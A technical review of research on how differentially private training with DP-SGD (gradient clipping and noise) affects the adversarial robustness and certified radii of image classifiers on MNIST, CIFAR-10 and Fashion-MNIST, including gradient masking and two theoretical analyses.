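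For CIFAR-10, Tursynbek and colleagues pretrained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and trained only the fully connected layers privately, with ρ = 1 and C = 3. Accuracy was 81.3% without privacy and 70.1% with it. They considered this gap too large for a useful comparison of accuracy under attack, so they reported only distances and curvature. Both mean distances fell by about 11%. The largest curvature eigenvalue rose, but some of the others did not.

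The printed CIFAR-10 distances cannot be right. For ordinary training, the L∞ distance is listed as 0.268 and the L2 distance as 0.178, but the L2 norm of a change is never smaller than its L∞ norm. Swapping the labels would remove the contradiction, but the two distances would still be suspiciously close, since on MNIST the L2 distance is about 13 times the L∞ distance. The 11% drop might still hold after a correction, but the absolute distances are unusable.

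### Separate sweeps of noise and clipping

Tursynbek and colleagues then ran three sweeps on MNIST and attacked each network with FGSM.

- Raising ρ at a fixed C lowered robustness.
- Raising C at a fixed ρ lowered it faster. The noise has standard deviation ρC, so this sweep relaxes the clipping and increases the noise together.
- Lowering C with the noise held at a fixed size also lowered robustness, along with clean accuracy.

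The last sweep was meant to isolate clipping, but it also changes the size of the noise relative to the gradient. Lowering C from 1 to 0.5 while the noise stays the same halves the largest contribution an example can make, so the noise is twice as large relative to that contribution. It also strengthens the privacy guarantee. The drop in robustness could therefore come from clipping, from the relatively larger noise, or from a network that has learned less.

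Boenisch and colleagues ran a cleaner test by clipping without adding any noise. They trained two small MNIST architectures, a version of LeNet and a custom network with larger filters, using ρ = 0, 1.3, 2 and 3 and C = 1, 3, 5 and 10. For each attack they used 1,000 test images that the model under attack classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy do not directly affect the results. The next table gives the L2 perturbation size that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool the network on every image, and the share of images on which the Boundary Attack succeeded with an L2 perturbation of size 1. A robust network has a large Carlini-Wagner perturbation size and a low Boundary Attack success rate.

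| Training | LeNet, size needed | LeNet, images fooled | Custom, size needed | Custom, images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 27.5% | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| ρ = 0, C = 1 | 1.11 | 38.0% | 1.41 | 19.5% |
| ρ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.06 | 38.5% | 1.37 | 21.6% |
| ρ = 3, C = 1 | 1.01 | 40.9% | 1.24 | 26.0% |
| ρ = 1.3, C = 3 | 1.03 | 41.3% | 1.17 | 26.6% |
| ρ = 1.3, C = 5 | 0.93 | 49.7% | 0.80 | 51.3% |
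| ρ = 0, C = 10 | 1.12 | 41.2% | 1.38 | 17.0% |
| ρ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 0.45 | 86.9% |
| ρ = 2, C = 10 | 0.63 | 65.2% | 0.29 | 98.3% |
| ρ = 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 0.50 | 93.6% |

Without noise, the choice between C = 1 and C = 10 makes little difference on either architecture. With noise, a large C makes the models much easier to attack. On LeNet, the size needed falls from 1.12 without noise to 0.15 at ρ = 3 when C = 10, but only from 1.11 to 1.01 when C = 1.

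The four models with ρ = 1.3 share the same batch size and number of steps, so they have the same privacy guarantee. Yet on the custom network, the Boundary Attack succeeds on 21.6% of the images at C = 1 and 86.9% at C = 10. Most of the loss of robustness in these experiments therefore comes from the choice of C.

The learning rate helps explain why C matters so much. Boenisch and colleagues kept it at 0.05 throughout, so raising C tenfold made the noise in every update ten times larger. If nothing pulled the weights back, the noise accumulated over the 12,000 steps would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 per weight at ρ = 1.3 and C = 1, and about 0.66 at ρ = 3 and C = 10. Reducing the learning rate in inverse proportion to C would have kept the noise in the weights constant, but neither study tried this. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis,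 also attributes part of the vulnerability of private networks to weights that grow as noise accumulates.

Mild settings gave different results on the two architectures. On the custom network, the private model with ρ = 1.3 and C = 1 was at least as robust as the ordinarily trained model. PGD did no better against the private model, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a larger change (1.37 compared with 1.20), and the Boundary Attack with an L2 size of 2 succeeded on 70.9% of the images, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary model. At size 1, the Boundary Attack did 2.5 points better against the private model, but with 1,000 images that difference could be chance.

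On LeNet, no private model was as robust as the ordinary one under PGD, Carlini-Wagner, or the Boundary Attack at size 1. The only partial exception was the Boundary Attack at size 2, which fooled about 76% of the images for the private models with C = 1 and 79.4% for the ordinary model. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD reduces robustness, but the results on the custom network show that it need not do so at mild settings.

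Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training. With no noise and C = 10, the custom network needed a change of 1.38, compared with 1.20 after ordinary training. If few gradients exceed a norm of 10, the two training procedures are almost the same, and the difference might come only from the random seed. Boenisch and colleagues do not report how many gradients were that large, and they list one result per setting.

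Neither study tested noise without clipping. *Inference and Interference* (2023) did, but it measured loss and accuracy, not robustness. In its experiments, noise alone left the final test accuracy unchanged, clipping alone slowed training, and the two together did the most harm because clipping kept the network from recovering from the noise. Robustness might show the same interaction, but we can't infer this from accuracy alone.

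### How gradient masking made private models look robust

In an exception to their other results, Tursynbek and colleagues found that at C = 3, accuracy under FGSM stopped falling once the perturbation was large, and at larger values of C it levelled off at a higher value. They took this as a sign that privacy and robustness can improve together, and suggested a possible connection with randomized smoothing, since DP-SGD and smoothing both use large Gaussian noise. But DP-SGD adds noise to gradients, not images, and the plateau has a simpler explanation.

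Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't help an attacker find misclassified images, even though such images are close to the original. This can happen in private networks.

1. A large C adds so much noise to each update that the weights become large and erratic.
2. Many hidden units then receive strongly negative inputs. A standard (ReLU) unit outputs zero for any negative input and has zero slope there, so no gradient passes through it. The units that remain active pass on very large values.
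3. The raw scores of the classes end up far apart. If the true class leads by more than about 100, the gradient of the loss shrinks by a factor of around e⁻¹⁰⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers may round to zero.
4. FGSM and PGD move each pixel according to the sign of its gradient. A gradient of zero has no sign, so the pixel stays where it is. Where the gradient is huge instead, the loss can change so abruptly that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the next.
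5. The attack stalls, however many steps it takes, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

Boenisch and colleagues found both symptoms in their private models, which had more zero gradients than the ordinary ones and also a wider range of gradient values. In the first fully connected layer of the custom network, gradients ranged from about −10 to 10 after ordinary training and from about −200 to 200 after private training.

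On the custom network with C = 10 and ρ = 2 or 3, PGD at s = 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success. These models looked robust under PGD but were among the most fragile in the study. The Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, succeeded on 98.3% and 93.6% of the images at perturbation size 1, compared with 19.1% for ordinary training.

Transfer tests gave consistent results. Boenisch and colleagues created adversarial images on one network and tried them on another, so the attack did not use the target's gradients. The models with plateaus appeared most vulnerable to these images. In general, images made on non-private networks fooled private ones more often than the reverse, and images made on private networks with a small C transferred best to other private networks.

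Another check is to let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can assign only one class to that grey image, so a working attack should fool it on about 90% of MNIST images. A success rate that levels off well below this indicates that the attack has failed.

Even the Carlini-Wagner attack can fool a model on every image without finding the smallest changes that work. Boenisch and colleagues deliberately trained three models with masked gradients, using ρ = 2 and C between 5 and 7. The attack fooled all three on every image, but it used changes of size 1.34 to 1.82, larger than for the ordinary model, and turned several images completely black. The Boundary Attack fooled the same models on 81% to 95% of the images with changes of size 1.

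Evaluators now often use AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a combination of four attacks with automatic convergence checks. One of the four, the Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a randomized ensemble for CIFAR-10 that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for the ensemble. They also note that the apparent robustness from private training had appeared only on MNIST and only at low accuracy.

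Gradient masking cannot inflate a certified radius in this way, because CERTIFY never uses a gradient. As a related check, Ford and colleagues recommend measuring any defence's accuracy under Gaussian noise. The defences they examined that only masked gradients did not improve this accuracy.

### Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise

Tursynbek and colleagues measured accuracy under Gaussian noise, as one of 31 corruptions of the MNIST test images. The corruptions come from *MNIST-C* (2019), whose final benchmark includes 15 of them but not Gaussian noise. This measurement is the closest in either study to what smoothing requires. An image's certified radius depends on the probability that the model classifies it correctly under noise, and accuracy on noisy images is the average of that probability.

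The table's row for Gaussian noise contains an error. It lists accuracies of 88.05% for ordinary training and 81.21% for DP-SGD, which differ by 6.84 points, but lists the difference as 13.33. The 88.05% also appears in the row for a striped corruption, where it fits the printed difference. If the correct accuracy for ordinary training under Gaussian noise is 94.54%, the difference is 13.33 points and the average over all 31 corruptions is the printed 90.72%, whereas 88.05% would give an average of 90.51%. The wrong number is therefore almost certainly the 88.05%, and the difference of 13.33 points is correct.

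With this correction, Gaussian noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 4.6 points and the private network's by 15.3. The drop also grows as either DP-SGD setting, ρ or C, increases. At C = 1, accuracy under Gaussian noise falls from 85.1% at ρ = 0.7 to 80.2% at ρ = 1.5, while clean accuracy falls by less than a point. At ρ = 1.3, accuracy under Gaussian noise falls from 82.7% at C = 0.8 to 79.9% at C = 1.2, while clean accuracy barely changes.

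Among the other corruptions, the private network does worst on those that lighten the black background. Its accuracy is 27.6% on brightened images, 27.0% with fog and 30.6% with frost, while the ordinary network stays above 91% on all three. Shot noise and speckle noise scale with each pixel's brightness, so they leave black pixels black. On these, the private network trails by only about 3 points, hardly more than on clean images. Gaussian noise also changes the background, and the gap there is between these extremes. The cause may be the same as in the example of the black corner pixel, since this network's fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, but Tursynbek and colleagues did not test this explanation.

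In Wu and colleagues' MNIST certification results, by contrast, the private network had the higher ACR at every noise level. The results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different networks and privacy settings and Tursynbek and colleagues do not give the standard deviation of their Gaussian noise. Average accuracy under noise also does not show how errors are distributed across images, which affects certification. A model has 80% accuracy under noise if it correctly classifies 80% of the noisy copies of every image, or all the copies of 80% of the images and none of the others. Every image receives a certificate for the correct class in the first case, but a fifth of the test set does not in the second.

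## What clipping does to hard examples

Clipping in DP-SGD shortens only large gradients, which tend to come from images that the network gets wrong. Private training might therefore leave rare or ambiguous images only partly learned. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why their private MNIST network is extremely sensitive to small changes in some test images.

### How clipping turns an update towards the easy examples

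The loss in these experiments is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Shamsabadi and Papernot write out the gradient of this loss layer by layer in *Losing Less* (2023). Every layer's gradient contains the error vector, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. This vector and the whole gradient are short when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, and usually long when the probability is 0.05.

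The next table adds up the gradients of a hypothetical batch of 100 images, with and without clipping. Ninety-five of the images are easy, and each has a gradient of norm 0.1 pointing east. The other five are hard, and each has a gradient of norm 10 pointing north.

| Clipping bound | Total from easy images | Total from hard images | Share from hard images | Angle to the unclipped update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
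| None | 9.5 | 50 | 84% | 0° |
| C = 1 | 9.5 | 5 | 34% | 51° |
| C = 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 76° |

At C = 0.1 every image counts equally, so five hard images in a hundred supply 5% of the total and the update points almost due east. This bound is realistic, since it gave the best clean accuracy on all three datasets among the five values that Wu and colleagues tried for DP-Gaussian. A higher learning rate does not help, because it lengthens the eastward and northward parts by the same factor.

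Real gradients point in more than two directions, but the right angle in the example is plausible. Xia, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared individual gradients with the batch average while training on MNIST with DP-SGD at ε = 3 in *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping*. Small gradients were often almost perpendicular to the average, and some pointed against it.

Noise adds to the disadvantage of an image that has few others like it. For MNIST, Shamsabadi and Papernot used C = 0.1 and ρ = 1.23, so a clipped image contributes at most 0.1 to the sum, while the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.123. Hundreds of similar images together easily outweigh that noise, but a single unusual one does not. DP-SGD can still learn the unusual image over many steps, because its gradient keeps pointing the same way while the noise partly cancels out. The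 easy images also lose influence as their gradients shrink. But each step uses up privacy budget, and training may end before the network has learned the unusual image.

### Evidence that private networks learn hard examples less well

Shamsabadi and Papernot trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from scratch and recorded its training accuracy for each class. After 20 passes over the data, ordinary training had reached 65% on cats and DP-SGD had reached 35%. On cars, they had reached 90% and 75%. On the four classes where ordinary training was least accurate (cat, dog, bird and deer), DP-SGD was behind by 30 points on average, compared with 21 points on the other six.

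A different loss function, which keeps gradients smaller and focuses on misclassified images later in training, raised the private network's accuracy on cats to 49%. With this loss, the clipped updates more often pointed in nearly the same direction as the unclipped ones. That fits the clipping explanation, although the loss also speeds up training.

*On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it varies the clipping threshold C. With a small C, hard classes lose much more of their gradient than easy ones. A larger C restores accuracy on the hard classes and slightly lowers it on the easier ones. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* reports that, within a single class, poorly written digits were more common among the MNIST digits a private network misclassified than among those it classified correctly.

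All of this concerns accuracy on clean images, not stability under noise.

### Three measures of sensitivity at a test image

To look at stability image by image, Wu and colleagues computed three quantities for every test image.

- The input gradient norm is the L2 norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It gives the fastest rate at which the loss can rise as the image starts to change.
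- The input Hessian spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. It measures how quickly that gradient itself can change.
- The local Lipschitz constant is the largest rate of change of the network's features within a small neighbourhood of the image.

The first two are different from the gradients that DP-SGD clips, which are taken with respect to the weights. For a small perturbation v, they limit the rise in the loss to roughly ‖v‖ times the gradient norm plus ½‖v‖² times the Hessian norm. The third is

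max ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ζ,

where h(x) is the output of the network's last layer but one and ζ is the size of the neighbourhood. Wu and colleagues searched for the maximum with PGD. The search can miss the true maximum, so it gives an estimate from below.

On MNIST, the ordinary network's input gradient norms form one broad peak, roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under DP-SGD, both the input gradient norms and the Hessian norms have two peaks. Most of the gradient norms are well below the ordinary network's peak, but a separate group of images has very large ones. Wu and colleagues call clipping the likely cause. They suggest that rare images that would dominate an ordinary update remain unlearned, and that the loss is still steep around them when training ends.

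The second peak cannot be the main reason for small certified radii. The ordinary network has no second peak, yet its ACR at σ = 0.5 is lower than the private network's. The unlearned digits are also too few to explain most of the small radii, since the private network correctly classifies the clean versions of most images that it cannot certify at a radius of 0.25.

### Other possible causes of the second peak

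Clipping may not be the only cause of the second peak. Shamsabadi and Papernot found that under DP-SGD with cross-entropy, the weights and the raw class scores grow very large, and *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* attributes such growth to the privacy noise. The gradient with respect to the pixels is a product of the error vector and the weights of every layer. When a network with large weights classifies an image correctly with high confidence, the error vector and the gradient are both almost zero. When it is wrong or uncertain, the large weights make the gradient very large. Large weights could therefore split the images into two groups even if clipping had affected them all equally.

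Noise can also slow training and so leave hard images unlearned. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of noise and clipping for RoBERTa, a language model, on sentiment classification. It compares full DP-SGD with training that clips gradients but adds no noise, at C = 0.1, 1 and 10 and with an automatic clipping rule. Validation loss was higher with noise at every checkpoint in all four comparisons. The gap was widest early in training and narrowed later. According to the paper, clipping may account for part of the difference in final performance.

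Wu and colleagues trained no smoothed networks with clipping alone or noise alone, so their histograms show only the combined effect of the two. If a network trained with clipping alone still had the second peak, the evidence that clipping causes it would be much stronger. If the peak appeared only with noise, weight growth or slow training would be the better explanation.

### How the measures relate to the certified radius

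Wu and colleagues next grouped the MNIST test images by certified radius at σ = 0.5 and took the logarithm of each measure's average within each group. For all three measures and across training methods, this logarithm falls as the radius grows. If it falls linearly, the average shrinks by the same factor with each extra 0.1 of radius. Averaging removes the spread within each group, so the plot doesn't show how well a measure predicts the radius of a single image.

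In the private networks, the local Lipschitz constant followed the certified radius most closely. Wu and colleagues checked this by splitting the images at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Images below each threshold had higher local Lipschitz constants on average than images above it. The gradient and the Hessian describe the loss at a single point and may be a poor guide to the loss farther away, whereas the Lipschitz estimate comes from an attack that searches a neighbourhood. The estimate also uses the network's features, which can change quickly even where high confidence leaves the loss almost flat.

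Even so, the neighbourhood is probably much smaller than the region that smoothing samples. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of an MNIST image has at least one pixel moved by about 1.6, more than the distance from black to white. A low Lipschitz constant near the clean image therefore cannot by itself explain a large radius. Both may depend on something else, such as how clearly a digit is written. The constant is also better for ranking images within a network than for ranking networks. DP-Stability, which adds a loss to DP-CERT, gives lower Lipschitz constants than DP-Gaussian but almost the same ACR.

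### PSAC as a test of the clipping explanation

If clipping bias were the main cause of small radii, a clipping rule with less bias should enlarge them. Per-sample adaptive clipping (PSAC), which Xia and colleagues devised, replaces each gradient g by

C · g / (‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r)),

where r is a constant between 0 and 1 (here r is not a radius). The result never has a norm above C, so the privacy analysis of DP-SGD still applies. Leaving C aside, the rule multiplies a very small gradient by about 1 and a large one by about 1/‖g‖.

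Xia and colleagues designed PSAC to improve on Auto-S, an earlier rule that divides each gradient by ‖g‖ + r. With r = 0.1, Auto-S multiplies the smallest gradients by almost 10, although they contribute little to the true average. On Fashion-MNIST, PSAC's updates matched the unclipped average more closely than Auto-S's did.

In the batch of 100 images, PSAC with r = 0.1 shortens each hard gradient to almost exactly C and each easy one to C/6. The hard images supply 24% of the total, compared with 9% under Auto-S and 5% under DP-SGD at C = 0.1. They supplied 84% before clipping, so PSAC removes only part of the bias. Plain DP-SGD at C = 1 does better in this example, with 34%, but it adds ten times as much noise as it does at C = 0.1.

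PSAC made private training slightly more accurate. Xia and colleagues' mean accuracy over five runs rose from 98.12% to 98.24% on MNIST and from 86.22% to 86.56% on Fashion-MNIST. Wu and colleagues found that PSAC also moved the input gradient norms towards those of ordinary training, as the clipping explanation predicts, though they call the improvement slight. The next table gives the certification results of their PSAC networks and the change from DP-SGD at the same privacy budget.

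| Dataset | σ | ACR with PSAC | Change in ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.608 | +0.002 | 88.5% | +0.2 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.383 | +0.039 | 55.9% | +5.9 |
| MNIST | 1 | 0.213 | −0.047 | 20.0% | +9.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 0.320 | −0.023 | 49.0% | −4.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 0.298 | −0.011 | 27.5% | −2.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.328 | −0.010 | 11.5% | −2.0 |
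| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.020 | −0.003 | 2.8% | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.056 | −0.001 | 9.8% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.023 | −0.006 | 4.2% | −1.7 |

With PSAC, the ACR rose in two of the nine settings and fell in seven. The best result was on MNIST at σ = 0.5, where it went from 0.344 to 0.383. DP-Gaussian reached 1.246 in the same setting, so PSAC's gain was about 4% as large. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, where the radii were already close to zero, the ACR went from 0.023 to 0.020. Many of these changes are small enough to come from the random seed.

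On MNIST at σ = 1, switching from DP-SGD to PSAC lowered the ACR from 0.260 to 0.213 but almost doubled the share of images certified at 0.25. The images certified at that radius can have an average radius of at most about 1.07 under PSAC and up to 2.5 under DP-SGD. Perhaps the DP-SGD network puts most noisy digits into one class and certifies that class at large radii, while the PSAC network separates more of them by small margins.

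Wu and colleagues also combined PSAC with DP-Gaussian on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Certified accuracy hardly changed at any of the three noise levels. So when the network trains on noisy images, reducing clipping bias with PSAC does not noticeably increase the radii.

A clipping rule that removed more of the bias would be a stricter test. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026), which minimises an upper bound on the bias, reviews several alternatives, including DiceSGD, which stores the part of the gradient that clipping cuts off and feeds it back into later steps. But DiceSGD must also clip the stored part and add noise to it, which makes the updates more variable. *SoftAdaClip* (2025), which clips gradients smoothly, reports lower loss than earlier private methods in nearly all its settings. One exception is an income dataset whose gradients were already small. However, PSAC's results are a reason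 to doubt that lower loss on clean data will bring larger certified radii.

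## Two theoretical analyses that reach opposite conclusions

*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) proves that a private classifier can withstand attacks better than an ordinary one. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen) reaches the opposite conclusion for small neural networks. Both analyses use simplified models and concern attacks, not randomized smoothing. For a linear classifier, though, the certified radius equals the distance an attacker must move an input to change its predicted class, so the linear case shows what each analysis would imply for certification.

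### The certified radius of a linear classifier

As an illustration, take a classifier that computes a score w·x + b and returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise η to the image, which changes the score by w·η. This change has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the classifier keeps its class with probability

pA = Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖)).

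Substituting this into r = σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives

r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The noise level cancels out, and the radius is simply the distance from the image to the decision boundary.

Suppose DP-SGD adds a random vector u to the weights, changing them from w to w + u. The score changes by u·x, which is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average margin stays the same. But the weight vector usually gets longer, because a random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to w. If u is exactly perpendicular to w and just as long, the new length is √2‖w‖, and a typical radius falls by about 29%. The radius falls by about 11% if u is half as long as w, and by about 55% if u is twice as long. With 784 pixels and ‖w‖ = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.036 on each weight makes u about as long as w.

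Large weights do not by themselves reduce a linear classifier's radii. Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies both the score and ‖w‖ by ten, so every radius stays the same. This also limits a proposal by Wu and colleagues, who suggest that the correlation between radius and local Lipschitz constant could help diagnose when a private model will fail. A linear classifier's score has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖ everywhere, so comparing two classifiers by that constant alone would be misleading unless their margins were similar.

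### How clipping can make a private classifier more robust

Bu and Zhang studied a problem with two equally common classes. Each of the d coordinates of an example has mean θ in one class and −θ in the other. The standard deviation is τ in the negative class and Kτ in the positive class, with K > 1, so the positive class is harder to classify. By symmetry, the best linear classifier gives every coordinate the same weight. Bu and Zhang therefore fixed all the weights at 1 and used private training to learn only the intercept b.

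An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to s moves the whole example towards the boundary. The error rate under this attack is

½Φ((b − d(θ − s)) / (√d·τ)) + ½Φ(−(b + d(θ − s)) / (K√d·τ)),

where the first term comes from the narrow class and the second from the wide one. The intercept with the lowest clean error, b₀, puts the boundary close to the narrow class, because few of its examples stray far from their mean. An attack moves all of them by the same amount, however, and can push most of the narrow class across at once. The best intercept therefore falls steadily as s grows.

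Bu and Zhang draw two conclusions from this. First, any private intercept below b₀ gives the best possible linear classifier against some attack size. Second, if the private intercept lies between b₀ and the best intercept for a given attack size s, the private classifier is more robust at that s than the classifier with intercept b₀. In that case, any intercept with better clean accuracy does worse under the attack. The second result also requires (K² + 1)s/(2K) < |θ − s| + |θ|.

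They expect a private intercept below b₀ because of clipping. The wide class produces more large gradients, which in ordinary training pull the boundary towards the narrow class. Clipping weakens that pull. The same loss of influence can leave hard images unlearned, but here it moves the boundary to a safer place. In a simulation with ε = 15, a weak privacy guarantee, the private intercept was close to the best one for s = 0.075 when θ was 1.

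Bu and Zhang's argument about clipping shows that clipped training could stay at a robust intercept, but not that it would move to one. They set the privacy noise to zero and assume a clipping threshold C so small that clipping gives every gradient the same length. When the classes are equally common, the upward and downward pulls on the intercept then cancel at the robust value, so training can stay there. But they also cancel at any other intercept where all the gradients are longer than C.

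Because the classifier is linear, these results also apply to certified accuracy. The next table shows this for d = 2, θ = 1, τ = 0.2 and K = 4, assuming exact values of pA. It compares the intercept that is best on clean data with the one that is best against s = 0.5, which corresponds to an L2 attack of size 0.71.

| Measure | b = 1.09, best on clean data | b = 0.41, best against s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
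| Clean accuracy | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Certified accuracy at r = 0.71 | 67% | 94% |
| Certified accuracy at r = 1.5 | 40% | 32% |
| ACR | 1.41 | 1.42 |

Lowering the intercept raises certified accuracy at the smaller radius by 27 points but hardly changes the ACR. The boundary moves away from one class and towards the other by the same distance, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Even if clipping has the effect that Bu and Zhang describe, in this model it redistributes the certified radii without enlarging them on average.

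### Private networks that resisted attacks better than ordinary ones

Bu and Zhang next tested real images. For CIFAR-10, they trained only a new last layer on top of SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. The private version satisfied ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The next table shows its accuracy on clean images and under PGD attacks of L∞ size 2/255, for a range of learning rates λ. In this sweep, the private training rescaled every gradient to length 1.

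| λ | Private, clean | Private, attacked | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% | not listed | not listed |
| 1/32 | 90.8% | 81.0% | 94.2% | 79.3% |
| 1/16 | 91.8% | 78.9% | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% | 94.4% | 74.2% |
| 1/4 | 92.5% | 58.3% | 94.5% | 66.2% |
| 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% | 94.6% | 55.9% |

Under attack, the best private model is only 1.5 points more accurate than the best ordinary model. The learning rate matters far more. Raising it from λ = 1/64 to λ = 1/2 gains the private model 3 points of clean accuracy but loses it 54 points under attack, with the same privacy guarantee. Someone who tuned a private model for clean accuracy would therefore choose one of its least robust versions.

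Bu and Zhang's advice to use a small C with a large learning rate λ seems to contradict the table, but the robustness they report came from small steps. If C is small enough to clip every gradient, the size of an update depends only on the product λC. This product was 0.4 in their most accurate settings at ε = 2 (λ = 4, C = 0.1) and 1/64, about 26 times smaller, in the robust settings they list for L2 attacks (λ = 1/16, C = 0.25). For L∞ attacks they list a product of 1/4 for a model with the same clean accuracy, but the sweep suggests that this entry is a mistake.

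In the linear illustration, each step adds noise proportional to λC to the weights, and this noise keeps accumulating after the useful signal has levelled off. This can't fully explain the loss of robustness, because the ordinary model, trained without privacy noise, also became much less robust at high learning rates.

The private model tuned for robustness had a clearer lead against stronger attacks. At an L∞ size of 4/255, it kept 68.9% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary model tuned the same way and 0.16% for the private model tuned for clean accuracy. At an L2 size of 0.5, the private and ordinary models tuned for robustness kept 72.0% and 63.3%, respectively.

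Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, reversed the private model's advantage over the ordinary one under L∞ attacks of size 4/255 and 8/255. When both models were trained this way, the ordinary model kept 83.1% accuracy at 4/255 and the private one 75.6%. At 8/255, they kept 67.0% and 53.6%.

Bu and Zhang also trained small convolutional networks from scratch on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They kept the private training settings fixed while varying ε, so these results show how robustness changes with the amount of noise. The next table reports results under L2 PGD attacks.

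| Test | Ordinary | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.2% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, attack of size 1 | 66.6% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 89.8% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack of size 0.5 | 25.2% | 46.1% | 54.3% | 59.2% |

Among the private models, those trained with less noise are more robust. But the ordinary models, trained without noise, are less robust than the models with ε = 8, so noise alone doesn't explain the results. Clipping might, since the ordinary models were trained without it. However, they also used a tenth of the learning rate, and Bu and Zhang trained no network with clipping alone in this experiment. When Boenisch and colleagues trained two architectures with clipping alone on MNIST, one became harder to fool and the other easier.

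All of Bu and Zhang's attacks used gradients, so gradient masking could still inflate some of these figures, and a gradient-free attack would be a better check. For CIFAR-10 they list a PGD step size of 0.1, several times the maximum allowed change, but APGD, which adjusts its own step size, gave almost the same accuracies. On Fashion-MNIST, at an L∞ size of 4/255, the ordinary model's accuracy was 64.4% under PGD and 53.4% under APGD, while the private model's at ε = 2 was 69.7% and 67.1%. The stronger attack thus widened the private model's lead, whereas masking in the private model alone would have led it to narrow.

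### Learning to be private and robust at the same time

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, examined what happens when a model must meet both demands during training. They analysed logistic regression on data that a linear boundary can separate. With a label y of +1 or −1, the loss under the worst L2 attack of size s is

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + s‖w‖)).

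The attack lowers the score in favour of the correct class by s‖w‖, so it changes the prediction once s exceeds the distance from x to the decision boundary. That distance also determines the smoothed classifier's certified radius.

Hayes and colleagues proved upper bounds on the training loss after t steps, with and without privacy and adversarial training. Privacy adds terms proportional to the number of inputs d and to the variance of the noise. One of them, λd(ρC/B)² in this report's notation, does not shrink with more training. Adversarial training replaces the data's margin with the margin minus s in part of the bound, which slows learning when s is a large share of the margin. The two effects add up almost independently. The gap between the bounds for adversarial and ordinary training grows with d when training is private, although it still closes after enough steps. Hayes and colleagues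 stress that they do not claim the bounds are tight.

On MNIST, they trained a three-layer convolutional network at ε = 3.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with C = 1. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 99.0% to 99.2% without privacy but lowered it from 96.1% to 94.4% with privacy. Under PGD, the private models' accuracy curves looked like shifted copies of the non-private models' curves. Adversarial training still helped the private models, but slightly less than it helped the non-private ones. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, in line with the predicted effect of more inputs.

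Hayes and colleagues also linked clipping to a more sharply curved loss. They trained 2,500 logistic regression models on MNIST with different values of s and C, and found the largest curvature when s was large and C small. Models with high curvature tended to have lower test accuracy. A second set of 2,500 models, trained with full differential privacy, showed similar trends as ε decreased. The curvature is with respect to the weights, so it concerns how hard the model is to train, not how quickly its prediction changes with the image.

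The experiments support this link better than the accompanying formula does. The formula gives the curvature at a finite optimum for a single input, but its derivation requires the attack's norm to equal the input's norm. For a weaker attack on separable data, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no finite optimum.

### How privacy noise enlarges the weights of a two-layer network

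Xu and Chen analysed a small convolutional network in which training changes a whole layer of filters. Each example has two patches of d numbers. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains random noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, and all the features are perpendicular. The network has m filters for each class. To score a class, it applies that class's filters to both patches, sets negative results to zero and averages the rest.

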